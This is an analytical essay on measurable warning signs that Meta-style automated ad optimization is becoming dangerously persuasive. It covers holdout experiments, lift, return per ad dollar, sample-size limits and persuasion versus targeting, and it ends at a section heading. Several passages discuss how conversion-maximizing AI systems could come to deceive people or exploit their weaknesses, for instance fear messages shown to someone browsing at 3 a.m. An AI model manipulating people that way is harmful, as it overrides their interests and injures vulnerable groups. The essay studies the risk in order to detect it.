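# Observable warning signs that commercial persuasion optimization is becoming dangerous

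## What commercial persuasion optimization is and what would count as danger

Commercial persuasion optimization is the use of software to improve advertising and sales messages by testing them on real customers. Mail-order firms did a slower version of this with coded coupons long before computers. In the current version, called closed-loop optimization, software records conversions (the actions advertisers pay to obtain, usually purchases or sign-ups), uses those records to choose or generate the next messages, and repeats the cycle automatically. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social’s automation race*, the six largest US social media companies (Meta, TikTok, Pinterest, Snap, Reddit and X) all offer automated campaign tools, often by default.

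A loop like this may only ever produce a better salesman. The worry is that enough rounds of it could produce something that gets people to act against their own interests, or that works as well on their politics as on their shopping. Sales figures can't separate these outcomes, so the practical question is which warning signs to watch, where a warning sign is a measurable quantity whose change should raise one's estimate that the optimization has become dangerous. There are four obvious candidates:

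- ads change each person's behaviour more than they used to;
- the effects last, and spread into what people believe;
- the optimizers settle on manipulation fitted to the individual;
- the messages improve faster than the choice of whom to show them to.

### One campaign through the loop

Suppose a small company sells mattresses online and wants to advertise on Facebook and Instagram, both of which Meta owns. The owner opens Ads Manager, Meta's tool for buying ads, picks an objective (sales), a budget and a country, and uploads some photos and text. Under Advantage+, Meta's suite of automated ad settings, the owner has little else to do. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), Meta's software then handles audience, placement, budget and the version of the ad that each person sees. If the owner enters a preferred audience, the software treats it as a suggestion, and only location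 and minimum age are hard limits in practice. Excluding even one placement removes the campaign from the automated tier.

By October 2025, Meta's sales, app and lead campaigns all had automation on by default, and ad revenue through it was running at $60 billion a year, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) put the annual rate at over $75 billion.

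Next the campaign needs variants. The owner can write them, generate them with Meta's AI tools, or do both. The tools make new images from old ones, animate stills, add music and suggest text, and by July 2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of them. The tools also make some edits that nobody requested, which has drawn complaints. *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) reports an interpretation of Meta's new terms that makes the advertiser responsible for these edits. Big brands have been much warier than small ones. Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* reports that Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, had yet to find a client willing to hand over the creative work. So at this step people still mostly control which variants go into the pool.

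When somebody opens Instagram, software picks an ad for that person, without human involvement, in the time it takes a page to load. A retrieval model called Andromeda cuts tens of millions of candidate ads down to thousands, and a second model, GEM, ranks the rest. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta added what it calls a Generative Recommender, which uses large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to predict the best match from both the content of the ads and the person's preferences.

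Andromeda has also changed what advertisers upload. They used to aim one fixed ad at a chosen segment. Agencies told Marketing Brew that it now works better to upload many distinct ads, show them to a broad audience, and let the models match messages to people. One agency head said a client's request for 300 pieces of creative grew to 1,000 as his team developed five new concepts for each of four customer types. The mattress company might show one person an ad about back pain, another a discount, and a third a photo of a sleeping baby. This is tailoring (fitting the message to the individual), even when people wrote every word.

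Some of those people buy a mattress, and Meta records the sale if it can. In April 2021 Apple removed most of the device identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Since then, Rijo explains, Meta has had to model the connections it can no longer observe, so some recorded conversions are statistical estimates. Even a perfectly recorded conversion doesn't show that the ad caused the purchase.

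The last step in the loop is using the results, which has a fast part and a slow part. In the fast part, purchase records feed the models that pick ads, and the models change their picks without human involvement. In the slow part, which is only partly automated, the results shape what the next ads look like. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported in June on a new end-to-end creative tool from Meta that shows marketers which ads perform and why, generates new ads from that analysis, and carries the results of each test round into the next. Meta was still testing the tool then, and by July it was talking about a rollout. Meta describes the tool as helping advertisers with their creative decisions, so a person still approves the next ad.

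Other pieces are at the announcement stage. Hutchinson (2026) reported in October, in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, that Meta's assistant for advertisers is to gain the ability to generate creative, update targeting and change budgets. PPC Land described a change planned for the summer of 2026, under which software would assemble an ad for each viewer from product data in real time. On Meta's October 2025 call, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sketched the end point, in which an advertiser supplies an objective and a bank account and the AI does everything else, including personalizing creative for different people. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that this could come by the end of 2026, but the media buyers Marketing Brew interviewed thought it was much further off.

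The main concern is the unfinished part, in which the loop writes messages as well as selecting them, because it can then find manipulation that nobody thought of. A loop that only selects is limited to whatever manipulation a person has already put into the pool, on purpose or by accident.

### Prediction, persuasion and manipulation

A rising count of conversions can come from three quite different things, and the first of them involves no influence at all.

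Let p₀ be the chance that someone buys a mattress if the company withholds its ad, and p₁ the chance if that person is eligible to see it. The ad's influence on that person is p₁ − p₀. Lift is the average influence across a group divided by the group's average p₀, which gives the extra conversions that ads cause as a percentage of those that would have happened without them. Suppose Anna already has the mattress in her online basket, so her p₀ is 0.50 and her p₁ is 0.51. Ben has barely thought about mattresses, so his p₀ is 0.01 and his p₁ is 0.03. The ad raises Ben's chance of buying by two percentage points and Anna's by only one, but a system that maximizes recorded conversions will spend its money on Anna because her p₁ is much higher. It selects people who are already likely to buy, so most of the purchases it records would have happened without the ad.

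This makes the gains that platforms announce hard to interpret. In July, Meta credited better models of users and better ranking with 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. In October, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*, Meta credited its Generative Recommender with a gain of nearly 2% among targeted audience segments, and an expansion of GEM with 9.6% more conversions inside apps. These are all improvements in choosing ads, and none of the figures separates the Bens from the Annas.

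Experiments that withhold ads at random can separate them, but they can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation, since both show up as p₁ − p₀. Meta's figure of $4.13 in revenue per ad dollar, which PPC Land describes as an estimate from randomized experiments, has the same limitation. If Ben buys a mattress, the sales record is the same in each of these three cases. If he buys because the ad truthfully told him that he could return it after 100 nights, he acted on a reason. If he buys because a countdown clock claimed that a permanent discount would end at midnight, the ad deceived him. If he buys because the software learned that he browses at 3 a.m. and showed him a frightening message about what bad sleep does to the heart, it exploited a weakness.

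Philosophers and computer scientists don't agree on a definition of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the attempts and sorted them along four axes:

- Incentives: does training reward the system for changing people?
- Intent: does the system do so through something like reasoning or planning toward its objective, and not by chance?
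- Covertness: how unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them?
- Harm: are they worse off than they would have been without it?

Each axis is hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them, for instance, can itself nudge them toward saying yes.

For ads, it is easier to work with a narrower definition of manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, not by giving them reasons. This definition doesn't require harm, because influence that bypasses reflection can be benign (the standard example is changing the default on organ-donor forms). It doesn't require intent either, because there is no accepted way to establish the intent of a ranking model. Leaving intent out has some support among philosophers. On one view that Carroll and colleagues cite, a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how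 to reach it, and a system that maximizes only conversions can fairly be called reckless about its means.

The incentives axis still matters because it explains how manipulation could appear without anyone designing it. Carroll and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows connect the system's actions, the things those actions affect, and the system's reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. In the mattress campaign, the path runs from the choice of ad, through Ben's state of mind, to the purchase, so from the first day the system has an incentive to change his state of mind.

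A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not act on it. It may have too little data or capacity to find the manipulative option, or its outputs may affect people so little that manipulation would gain it little. The incentive should therefore get stronger as the system gets better at influencing people, which is one reason to expect trouble to arrive late and then grow. The period over which the system collects reward also matters. A recommender can't addict someone in a single step, and likewise an optimizer rewarded for one mattress sale has less room for manipulation than one rewarded for a customer's spending over a year.

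### Three meanings of "dangerous"

People who call persuasive AI dangerous can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

In the plainest sense, commercial persuasion optimization becomes dangerous when its effects are large enough to override people's own interests, so that customers in general buy things they would refuse when calm. There is no agreed threshold for this. Ordinary advertising already gets people to buy things they regret, so a claim of danger has to be about the size of the effect.

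A second meaning of danger is that the ability to persuade carries over from shopping to politics or belief. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that credits many of its ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, offers two bars for how strong that ability would have to be, both far above what any mattress ad achieves. The bar for "highly competent persuasion" is that people who know they are talking to an AI that may be lying can talk to it for as long as they like, and about half of them then trust it over other sources of information for at least the next few days. The bar for "moderately competent" persuasion is an AI companion that, after some months, sways a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.

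The third meaning is severe harm to a small group, which averages hide. Suppose a million people see an ad and it causes 1,000 extra purchases. Perhaps everyone became 0.1 percentage points more likely to buy, or perhaps the ad had no effect on 999,000 people and made the other 1,000, who would never have bought, certain to buy. Neither case is alarming if the product is a mattress, but the second is very bad if the product is an online casino and the 1,000 are compulsive gamblers. The advertiser's dashboard looks the same in both cases.

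The four candidate signs bear on different dangers. A growing average change in each person's behaviour bears most directly on overriding people's interests, because it measures the size of the effect, but an average can miss the gamblers. Persistence (how much of an effect remains after a stated time) and spillover into beliefs bear on the carry-over to politics. If mattress ads change only which mattress people buy this month, little can carry over. If optimizers settle on manipulation fitted to individuals, that would be the main sign of harm to a small group, because exploiting a weakness requires finding the people who have it. It would also bear on overriding interests, because manipulation is the most likely way to do that.

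Messages improving faster than targeting is the least direct of the four signs. A model that has become good at writing persuasive messages can probably write them about other things, including elections, while skill at finding mattress buyers is less likely to transfer. So this sign bears mainly on carry-over, and it would be evidence of a skill rather than of harm.

### Why look at commerce first

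*Risks from AI persuasion* argues for starting with advertising because persuasion is a natural, profitable and easy-to-train use of machine learning. It puts the digital advertising industry at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at perhaps tens of billions. Persuasion is easy to train because each attempt is short, produces a result quickly and can be repeated in enormous numbers. Testing two versions of an ad against each other already yields a training signal.

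As an alternative, the essay considers paying people to talk to the system and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour and ten minutes a chat, $100 million would buy 30 million conversations. Meta took in $63.1 billion in ad revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to AdExchanger. That is more than 600 times the hypothetical budget, and Meta gets its feedback as a by-product.

Persuasive skill might also arrive before AI systems can pursue strategies over months, because persuading someone within minutes or hours takes only short-range planning. The author gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be feasible at least a year before such long-range planning, and 30% each to a companion and an assistant with moderate powers of persuasion, but called the numbers "very made-up". The author also rated the whole threat at perhaps a tenth of the size of more standard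 scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals of their own.

The reply is that purchases are easy to influence and may reveal little about beliefs. People who see a mattress ad often want a mattress already, and switching brands doesn't threaten their friendships or self-image. Political loyalties are harder to change. The essay itself notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and that studies of propaganda tend to find effects of one or two points of vote share, though mostly from very light exposure. It also argues that people who were easily manipulated by strangers would have fared badly in evolution, so brief contact with an untrusted party, such as an ad, shouldn't change anything important. On this view, the place to look for danger is where people spend hours with an AI they have come to trust.

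One weakness of the reply is that purchases are better evidence than they seem. According to the essay, what people say right after a persuasion attempt may be a poor signal, because people often don't act on the beliefs they profess. A purchase costs money, so it avoids that problem, but like those statements it is only short-term evidence.

The other is that more selling is happening through conversation. More than a million businesses a week now use Meta's AI agents to talk to customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's July 2026 call that he expects to price more of these products the way Meta prices ads, with businesses paying only when they get results. Meta would then have the same financial incentive to get results from a long chat with a friendly AI shop assistant as it now has with a banner ad.

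Commerce seems like the right first place to look for two of the three dangers, ads overriding people's interests and ads ruining a vulnerable minority, because both would happen in shopping itself, with people's actual money. It is a weak guide to the third, that commercial persuasion carries over to politics. Sales data could raise that suspicion, but only measuring beliefs could confirm it.

### Four tests of a good warning sign

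A useful warning sign should appear early, have few innocent explanations, be observable, and be hard to game. A platform's ad revenue is a helpful test case for these criteria, though nobody seriously proposes it as a warning sign. Meta's ad revenue grew 27% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Revenue is a late warning sign. It changes only after the optimization loop has already affected millions of people, whereas a good sign would change while the effects were still small enough to reverse. Revenue growth also has many innocent explanations. Meta showed 14% more ads at prices 12% higher, which accounts for its whole revenue increase, and it attributed the higher prices to better ad performance, a stronger economy and currency movements. Only better ad performance has any bearing on persuasion, and most of that could come from cases like Anna's. Earlier signs tend to be harder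 to interpret, because a holiday season or a new phone can also cause a small change.

Revenue is at least observable, because Meta has to publish it, but most of the interesting quantities are not. Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it when the findings might embarrass them. A warning sign that only the platform can see is still useful, but much less so than one that a regulator or a university could check.

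A company can game a measure by choosing the week, sample or definition that makes it look best. Optimization can also distort the measure without anyone intending it. Suppose a platform has reviewers remove any ad they recognise as manipulative. The manipulative ads they miss stay in the pool and keep earning conversions. After enough rounds, the reviewers count fewer manipulative ads, but the amount of manipulation may not have fallen.

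## What randomized holdout tests show about the effect of ads on each person

If ads are changing each person's behaviour more than they used to, holdout tests should show it. A holdout test withholds an advertiser's ads from a randomly chosen group and compares that group's behaviour with that of people who could see the ads. Advertisers mostly run these tests to find out whether their ads are profitable, but the results are also the best available measure of how strongly ads affect people. They show fairly clearly how strong ads were in early 2020, but much less clearly how much stronger ads have become since.

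### How the test works

The mattress company could test its ad with Conversion Lift, a Meta tool that costs advertisers nothing extra. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes the procedure. Software randomly assigns each person in the target audience to a test group, whose members may see the mattress ad, or a control group, whose members can't. When someone opens Instagram, an auction decides which ad fills the slot, and the mattress ad competes whichever group the person is in. If it wins and the person is in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up ad instead. At the end, Meta counts purchases in each group among everyone for whom the mattress ad entered at least one auction, so the two groups differ only in whether they could see it.

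Many people in the test group don't see the ad either, because they stop scrolling too soon or another advertiser outbids the mattress company. Comparing them with the people who saw the ad can't replace a control group, because the two groups differ in other ways. People who saw the ad spend more time online, where they also shop, and Meta's software is more likely to show the ad to people like Anna.

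Gordon and his co-authors tested whether statistical adjustment could replace a random control group. They took 663 Facebook experiments, ignored the control groups, and estimated the ads' effects by adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. For purchases, app launches and registrations, the median lift in the experiments was 5%. The better of their two methods estimated 24%, and the other estimated 64%. An advertiser has much less data than Facebook and would presumably do no better, so a claim that ads have become stronger is not very reliable without a random control group.

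Even in a perfect holdout test, people in the control group still see other ads, possibly from a rival mattress company. If Ben would buy whichever mattress he saw advertised, the test counts an extra sale for the advertiser, though he buys one mattress either way. Adding up holdout results across advertisers therefore overstates how much advertising as a whole changes what people do.

Meta has a group of users who see no ads, which it would need to measure the effect of advertising as a whole. According to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media*, a 2022 survey experiment found that people who saw no ads in their News Feed put nearly the same dollar value on Facebook as people who did. This result measures how much ads bother people. Comparing what the two groups buy would be a much better test of how much ads influence them.

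### Three measures from one test

Say the mattress ad could reach a million people, and Meta puts 900,000 in the test group and holds out 100,000, a typical split. In the held-out group 1,000 people buy a mattress (1.00%), and in the test group 9,810 do (1.09%). Three quarters of the test group, or 675,000 people, actually saw the ad. The average order is $800 and the campaign cost $202,500. From these numbers one can calculate:

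- **Lift** = (test rate − held-out rate) ÷ held-out rate = 0.09 ÷ 1.00 = 9%.
- **Effect per person reached** = (test rate − held-out rate) ÷ share of the test group that saw the ad = 0.09 ÷ 0.75 = 0.12 percentage points, or 12 extra purchases per 10,000 people reached.
- **Return per ad dollar** = extra purchases × average order ÷ ad spending = 810 × $800 ÷ $202,500 = $3.20.

The formula for people reached assumes that an ad affects only the people who see it, so the whole difference between the groups must come from them. Gordon and his co-authors define lift slightly differently, as the ad's effect on the people who saw it divided by what those same people would have done without it.

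If we divide the top and bottom of the last formula by the number of people reached, we get a more revealing version:

return per ad dollar = effect per person reached × average order ÷ cost per person reached

All three quantities affect the return, but only the effect per person has much to do with influence. Each row of the table below shows the same mattress campaign with one or two things changed.

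| What changes | Extra purchases per 10,000 reached | Average order | Cost per person reached | Return per ad dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | $800 | 30¢ | $3.20 |
| Reach gets cheaper | 12 | $800 | 26.7¢ | $3.60 |
| Orders get larger | 12 | $900 | 30¢ | $3.60 |
| Ads work better | 13.5 | $800 | 30¢ | $3.60 |
| Ads work twice as well, and their price doubles | 24 | $800 | 60¢ | $3.20 |

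A rise in the return from $3.20 to $3.60 could mean that ads had become 12.5% more effective or that mattresses had gone up in price.

The bottom row is more worrying, and it is plausible. Companies whose ads sell more per person can afford to bid more, and competition in the auction passes much of the gain to Meta. So ads could get a lot better at influencing people while the return per dollar stayed flat.

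Lift has a different problem because it depends on how many people would have bought anyway. An unknown shop that makes ten sales a month without ads and ten more because of them has a lift of 100%. A famous retailer could run an equally persuasive ad to the same people and have a lift of 1%. The effect per person reached is the best of the three measures for spotting dangerous persuasion.

### What the large collections of experiments found

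The 663 experiments are a random sample of the large tests that US advertisers started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. To qualify, a test needed at least a million people in its test group and at least 5,000 conversions there for the outcome being measured. Most advertisers tracked several outcomes, so the sample yields 1,673 results. The median experiment ran for 30 days and covered 7.4 million people.

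Average lift was 52% and median lift was 9%, so a minority of campaigns with very large lifts must be pulling up the average. Many of those campaigns probably had very few sales to begin with. Both figures also mix purchases with actions that take less commitment. Median lift was 29% for early steps such as viewing a page, 18% for middle steps such as putting something in a basket, and 5% for purchases, app launches and registrations.

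The effects are tiny in absolute terms. For every 10,000 people who saw the ads, the median campaign caused about 30 extra early steps toward a purchase, 10 extra middle steps, and 2 extra purchases or similar actions. The median effect on purchases and similar actions was 0.0036 standard deviations, while psychologists conventionally call an effect of about 0.2 "small". About 40% of the tests that measured these final actions found no statistically reliable effect, although most of them had millions of participants. Gordon and colleagues note that Garrett Johnson and his co-authors found about the same median lift in 432 experiments on Google's display network.

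These results come from advertisers who chose to run experiments, and other advertisers may do better or worse. Moakler worked at Meta, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer had been part-time employees there.

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) uses 2,226 results from 839 Meta experiments. These experiments started in the same four months and include all the experiments in the earlier collection, so the two papers together can't show a trend. They cover ads from a single period, before generative tools and Apple's 2021 privacy change.

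Many advertisers don't run holdout tests and instead count last-click conversions, which are purchases by people who recently clicked on the ad. In the 2026 paper, this count was on average a third higher than the number of sales the ads had caused, and in travel it was twice as high. The paper presents a model, trained on the experiments, that predicts a campaign's true effect from its click counts, settings and other records. Across campaigns, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, against 19% for raw click counts. Amazon already uses a version of the method, and Meta has developed a similar one.

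A platform that replaced most of its holdout tests with predictions like these would be late to notice if ads suddenly became much more persuasive. The model learns from past experiments how clicks relate to extra sales, and it would keep applying the old relationship until new experiments corrected it. That relationship drifts even in calm conditions. Models trained on 2019 campaigns explained 60% of the variation among 2020 campaigns, compared with 81% for models trained on 2020 campaigns.

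In *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) tested nearly all eligible advertisers instead of relying on volunteers. They included every US campaign on Facebook and Instagram that Meta was optimizing for purchases in the week of April 11–17, 2022, if the advertiser had bought Meta ads in the previous 90 days and had Meta's tracking code on its website. This covered more than 700,000 campaigns from about 210,000 advertisers. For each campaign, they set aside 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget, and withheld the ads from a tenth of the people set aside.

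The paper on the 2022 sample found that each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of sales, and that winning one extra customer cost about $55. The data contain 8.9 million purchases and 3.94 billion pairings of a person with a campaign, which works out at roughly one extra purchase for every 2,000 pairings. The paper's figures for lift are inconsistent. The introduction gives increases of 25% in purchases and 13% in customers, while the results section gives 29% and 30%. All of these are well above the 5% median in the older experiments, probably in large part because the 2022 sample includes many small firms from which few people would have bought without seeing an ad.

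Advertisers who had spent less than the median amount on Meta in the past got about $1.50 in revenue per dollar of ads, while those above the median got well over $3. The fifth with the least past spending got back less than a dollar, so some of those firms were losing money on the ads even before they paid for the goods.

Where advertisers kept changing a campaign's budget, audience or ads, older campaigns had higher returns than younger ones. Campaigns that advertisers never changed showed no lasting improvement with age. Tadelis and his co-authors conclude that the advertisers were learning and that the algorithm's learning within a campaign mattered little by comparison. This result calls for caution because it compares different campaigns, and people cancel bad ones. Still, the automated part of closed-loop optimization doesn't seem to have been improving campaigns much by itself in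 2022.

Four of the seven authors were Meta employees who owned its stock, and Meta paid the other three for some of their work through a consulting firm. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. This matters because the $3.31 figure began a series that Meta uses in its marketing.

### Meta's return-per-dollar series

Meta has repeated the experiment at least twice. In *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs*, Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, put the U.S. return at $3.71 for 2024. He described the source as a large randomized trial that replicated the earlier method. The 2026 figure is $4.13. PPC Land reports that it comes from more than a million campaigns between April 13 and 20, and that Meta used the method of the 2023 paper.

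The return rose by 12.1% from 2022 to 2024 and by 11.3% from 2024 to 2026, or a little under 6% a year in both periods. Growth did not accelerate, although Meta was automating much of its ad system at the time. Two growth rates are weak evidence of a trend, and Kaplan gives no margin of error for the 2024 figure, while PPC Land gives none for the 2026 figure. But if ads had become dramatically better at getting people to buy, and ad prices had stayed the same, the second increase should have been larger.

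The 2022 and 2024 figures are both for the United States, and The Media Leader's *Meta leans more heavily in to AI* (2024) reports that Meta called the 2024 study "equivalent" to the 2022 one. For the 2026 figure, neither PPC Land nor TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) names a country. Both report a 25% rise since 2022, which matches the increase from the American figure of $3.31, so Meta evidently treats the figures as comparable. If the 2026 study included Europe, that would probably change little, because the European return in 2024 was €3.79 per euro, close to that year's American figure. Including other regions could matter more. The timing also differs, since the 2022 test ended on Easter Sunday and the 2026 test began more than a week after Easter.

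Changes in tracking could matter much more than the calendar. A holdout test counts only the purchases that Meta records, so if Meta misses the same fraction of purchases in both groups, it misses that fraction of the ads' effect too. Apple's privacy change had cut off much of Meta's tracking a year before the 2022 test. Since then, Meta has encouraged advertisers to send purchase records straight from their own servers, which catches some sales that browser tracking would miss. If, hypothetically, Meta recorded 72% of purchases in 2022 and 90% in 2026, that alone would produce the entire 25% rise, even if no ad had become more effective. Meta can also miss sales in physical shops. Tadelis and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment with a large retailer in which 93% of the extra sales happened in stores, so a shift of shopping from stores to websites would also raise the measured return.

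Kaplan also reported a return of $4.52 for advertisers who use Meta's new AI tools, 22% above the average. This is weaker evidence than the other figures because the method randomizes which people can see an ad but lets advertisers choose their own tools. The 22% may partly reflect better advertisers adopting the tools first. The 2022 study found the opposite pattern for another optional tool, with lower returns for campaigns that had opted in to automatic audience expansion than for campaigns that hadn't.

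The figures in the series also don't separate the effect of better messages from that of better targeting. An experiment that removed the data Meta collects from other companies' websites showed that targeting data alone can considerably change the cost of winning a customer.

### Estimating sales per person from outside

The return per dollar says how well advertisers' money works, and somebody worried about persuasion wants to know how much ads change the behaviour of a person. Outsiders can make a rough estimate:

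sales caused per person = ads seen per person × price per ad × return per ad dollar

The first two terms multiply to ad revenue per person, which anyone can work out from a platform's financial reports.

Meta claimed that its ads generated about $180 billion in US sales in 2024, according to The Media Leader. At $3.71 in sales per dollar of advertising, that implies $48.5 billion of ad spending. For each of the roughly 340 million US residents, that is about $143 of advertising a year and $530 of sales, which is about $10 of sales a week.

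The $530 probably overestimates how much ads change people's total spending, because part of it would otherwise have gone to a rival seller. The calculation also applies the measured return to all of Meta's ad revenue, although the original experiment covered only campaigns aimed at purchases. However, the experiments mostly miss sales in physical shops, which lowers the estimate.

The change in this estimate matters more as a warning sign than its level. Kaplan reported that the economic activity linked to Meta's ads in 2024 was 32.5% higher than in an identical study from 2022. If both studies used the same multipliers to convert sales to economic activity, the sales that ads caused also rose by about 32.5%. The return per dollar rose by 12%, so the rest of the increase came from advertisers spending about 18% more.

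More recent growth is faster. If the return per dollar rose by another 5.5% or so in the year to the second quarter of 2026, when Meta's ad revenue grew 27%, the sales caused by ads grew by about 34%, minus whatever share came from new users. Most of this acceleration isn't alarming. Meta showed 14% more ads, and a person who sees 14% more equally persuasive ads will buy more. The estimate also rises when a company moves its budget from television to Instagram, even if its ads influence people no more than they did on television.

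The sales caused by each ad equal its price multiplied by the return per dollar. Meta's price per ad rose by 12% in that year, so on the same assumption the sales per ad rose by about 18%, about three times as fast as the return per dollar. Sales per ad are probably the closest an outsider can get to measuring the effect of an ad on a person. This pattern is what one would expect if better ads were pushing up auction prices. But better ads were only one of the reasons Meta gave for the higher prices, and inflation, larger orders and better targeting would all raise sales per ad. The calculation also combines worldwide prices with a return that may be only American. The 18% rise deserves a follow-up by people with better data, but by itself it isn't good evidence of danger.

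### How many people it takes to see a change

Could an advertiser settle the matter by running a holdout test every year? Generally it couldn't, because of the sample sizes.

A purchase is a rare event and ads change its probability only slightly, so a test needs many people to distinguish the effect from chance. Let p be the share of people who would buy without the ad. With two equal groups, the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect) require about

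people per group = 15.7 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × lift²)

If 1% of people would buy without seeing the ads and the lift is 9%, a holdout test needs about 190,000 people per group to detect it. Many advertisers could run a test that large.

To detect a rise in lift from 9% to 10% between one year and the next, an advertiser would need about 31 million people in each of four groups, two for each year. Random error from four groups instead of two doubles the required size of each group. The rise is also only a ninth as large as the 9% lift, and because the required size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, this multiplies it by another 81.

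Advertisers don't like withholding ads and usually hold out only a tenth of the audience, which raises the number of people the test needs to about 173 million in each year. The median experiment in the 2019–20 collection had 7.4 million.

Effects on real purchases tend to be even harder to measure. The older experiments had a median effect of 2 extra buyers per 10,000 people reached and a median lift of 5%, so roughly 0.4% of people would have bought anyway. This estimate divides one median by another, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. To detect a rise in lift from 5% to 5.5%, meaning the ads had become a tenth more effective, a campaign would need about 310 million people in each of four groups, with each group nearly as large as the population of the United States.

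Lewis and Rao (2013), who worked at Google and Microsoft, looked at 25 online ad experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, which had spent a total of $2.8 million on the ads. They found very weak evidence on returns, because what each person spends is extremely volatile compared with what an ad costs per person. They calculated that an experiment typically needs more than ten million person-weeks to give an informative estimate.

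Suppose a campaign costs 10 cents per person and the firm keeps half of each sale as profit, so the campaign breaks even if the ads add 20 cents of sales per person. Suppose also that sales per person have a standard deviation of $50, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. A holdout test then needs about a million people per group to distinguish a break-even campaign from one that has no effect. Distinguishing a campaign that returns 10% more than it costs from one that breaks even means detecting a difference of 2 cents in sales per person, which takes about 98 million people per group.

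Lewis and Rao were worried about advertisers wasting money, but their argument also implies that ads could become steadily more powerful for years without any single advertiser being able to tell, even if every advertiser ran tests.

Pooling the 663 experiments gives 7.9 billion observations, each of one person in one experiment, which is enough to detect a change of one percentage point in average lift. But the mix of campaigns changes from year to year, and the differences between advertisers in the 2022 data are much larger than that. A better design would repeat the same test every year on a fixed panel of advertisers, with the same outcome, the same kind of audience and the same number of ads per person, and would report the effect per person reached. Meta has the data to do this, while an advertiser sees only the results of its own tests.

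### What size and shape of change would be alarming

There's no accepted threshold for an alarming effect. Suppose we started to worry that ads were overriding people's interests when an ordinary ad, shown to a broad audience, made 1 person in 100 buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. This figure is arbitrary and may be too cautious for cheap products. It is about fifty times the effect of the median campaign in 2019–20, which caused about 2 extra purchases or similar actions per 10,000 people reached. If the effect per person grew at the rate of Meta's return per dollar, it would take about 70 years to reach 1 in 100. At the 18% a year suggested by the calculation of sales per ad, it would take about 24 years, and if the effect doubled every year, less than six.

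The growth rate of the return per dollar matters much more than its current level, so the warning sign would be an increase in that rate. If the return keeps rising at its recent pace, Meta should announce about $4.60 in 2028. A figure of about $5.15 would mean that the pace had doubled. Because a figure like that has several innocent explanations, I would then demand data from Meta on the effect per person, ad prices and order sizes. I would ask for the same data if the return stayed on trend while ad prices rose sharply.

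A sudden jump in lift would be more alarming than a gradual rise, especially if it followed a change in the software that writes or selects ads and appeared at once for many unrelated advertisers. Seasons and the state of the economy also affect the control group, so they explain a jump in lift less easily than a rise in revenue. A doubling of lift would also be much easier to detect than a rise from 9% to 10%. With a 1% purchase rate and a tenth of the audience held out, about 2 million people a year would be enough to detect a doubling, well within the size of the older experiments.

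It would also be worrying if nearly all tests began to find an effect. About 40% of the older tests of purchases and similar outcomes found no reliable effect. Some of those ads surely had an effect that the test was too small to detect, but a lot of advertising doesn't work very well on people who don't want the product. If tests of the same size began to find an effect 90% of the time, ads would be working for products and audiences where they used to fail.

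The 2022 finding about neglected campaigns suggests also comparing how untouched campaigns perform as they age. If they started to improve and kept improving for months, the automated loop would be learning to sell without the advertiser's help. Better targeting could also produce that pattern, so the next step would be to check where the extra sales came from. Meta already estimates how likely each person is to act on an ad before showing it. If most of the growth came from people like Anna, who were likely to buy anyway, the system would probably just be getting better at finding them. If it came from people Meta's models had rated very unlikely to buy, with the audience held fixed, that would look much more like persuasion.

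None of these comparisons would detect harm to a small group, such as the compulsive gamblers, unless someone decided beforehand to report that group's results separately.

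## Experiments that separate better messages from better targeting

The effect of ads per person reached can grow because the ads change people more or because the software gets better at finding people who were already susceptible to ads. An ordinary holdout test can't tell these two causes apart, since it measures the combined effect of the message and the audience.

The difference matters because targeting can improve results only up to a limit. Suppose the mattress ad works on only 1 person in 100, and raises that person's chance of buying by 10 percentage points. Showing it to a million people causes 1,000 extra sales, or 10 per 10,000 people reached. Now suppose Meta's software learns to pick out the 10,000 people on whom the ad works, and shows it only to them. The ad still causes 1,000 extra sales, but that is now 1,000 per 10,000 people reached. The measured effect is 100 times larger,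 although the ad influences each of those people exactly as much as before.

However well a message is targeted, it can't cause more sales than it would if shown to everyone it works on. A better message can exceed that limit by working on people the old one didn't persuade. A persuasion gain (improvement from the message itself, with the audience held fixed) therefore means that ads are changing people more. A targeting gain (improvement from better choices about who sees a message) mostly means that the software has found more of the people who were already close to buying.

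The ceiling doesn't protect small groups. An online casino that can find every compulsive gambler will do much more harm than one that reaches a few of them by luck, even if both use the same ad.

### The two-by-two experiment

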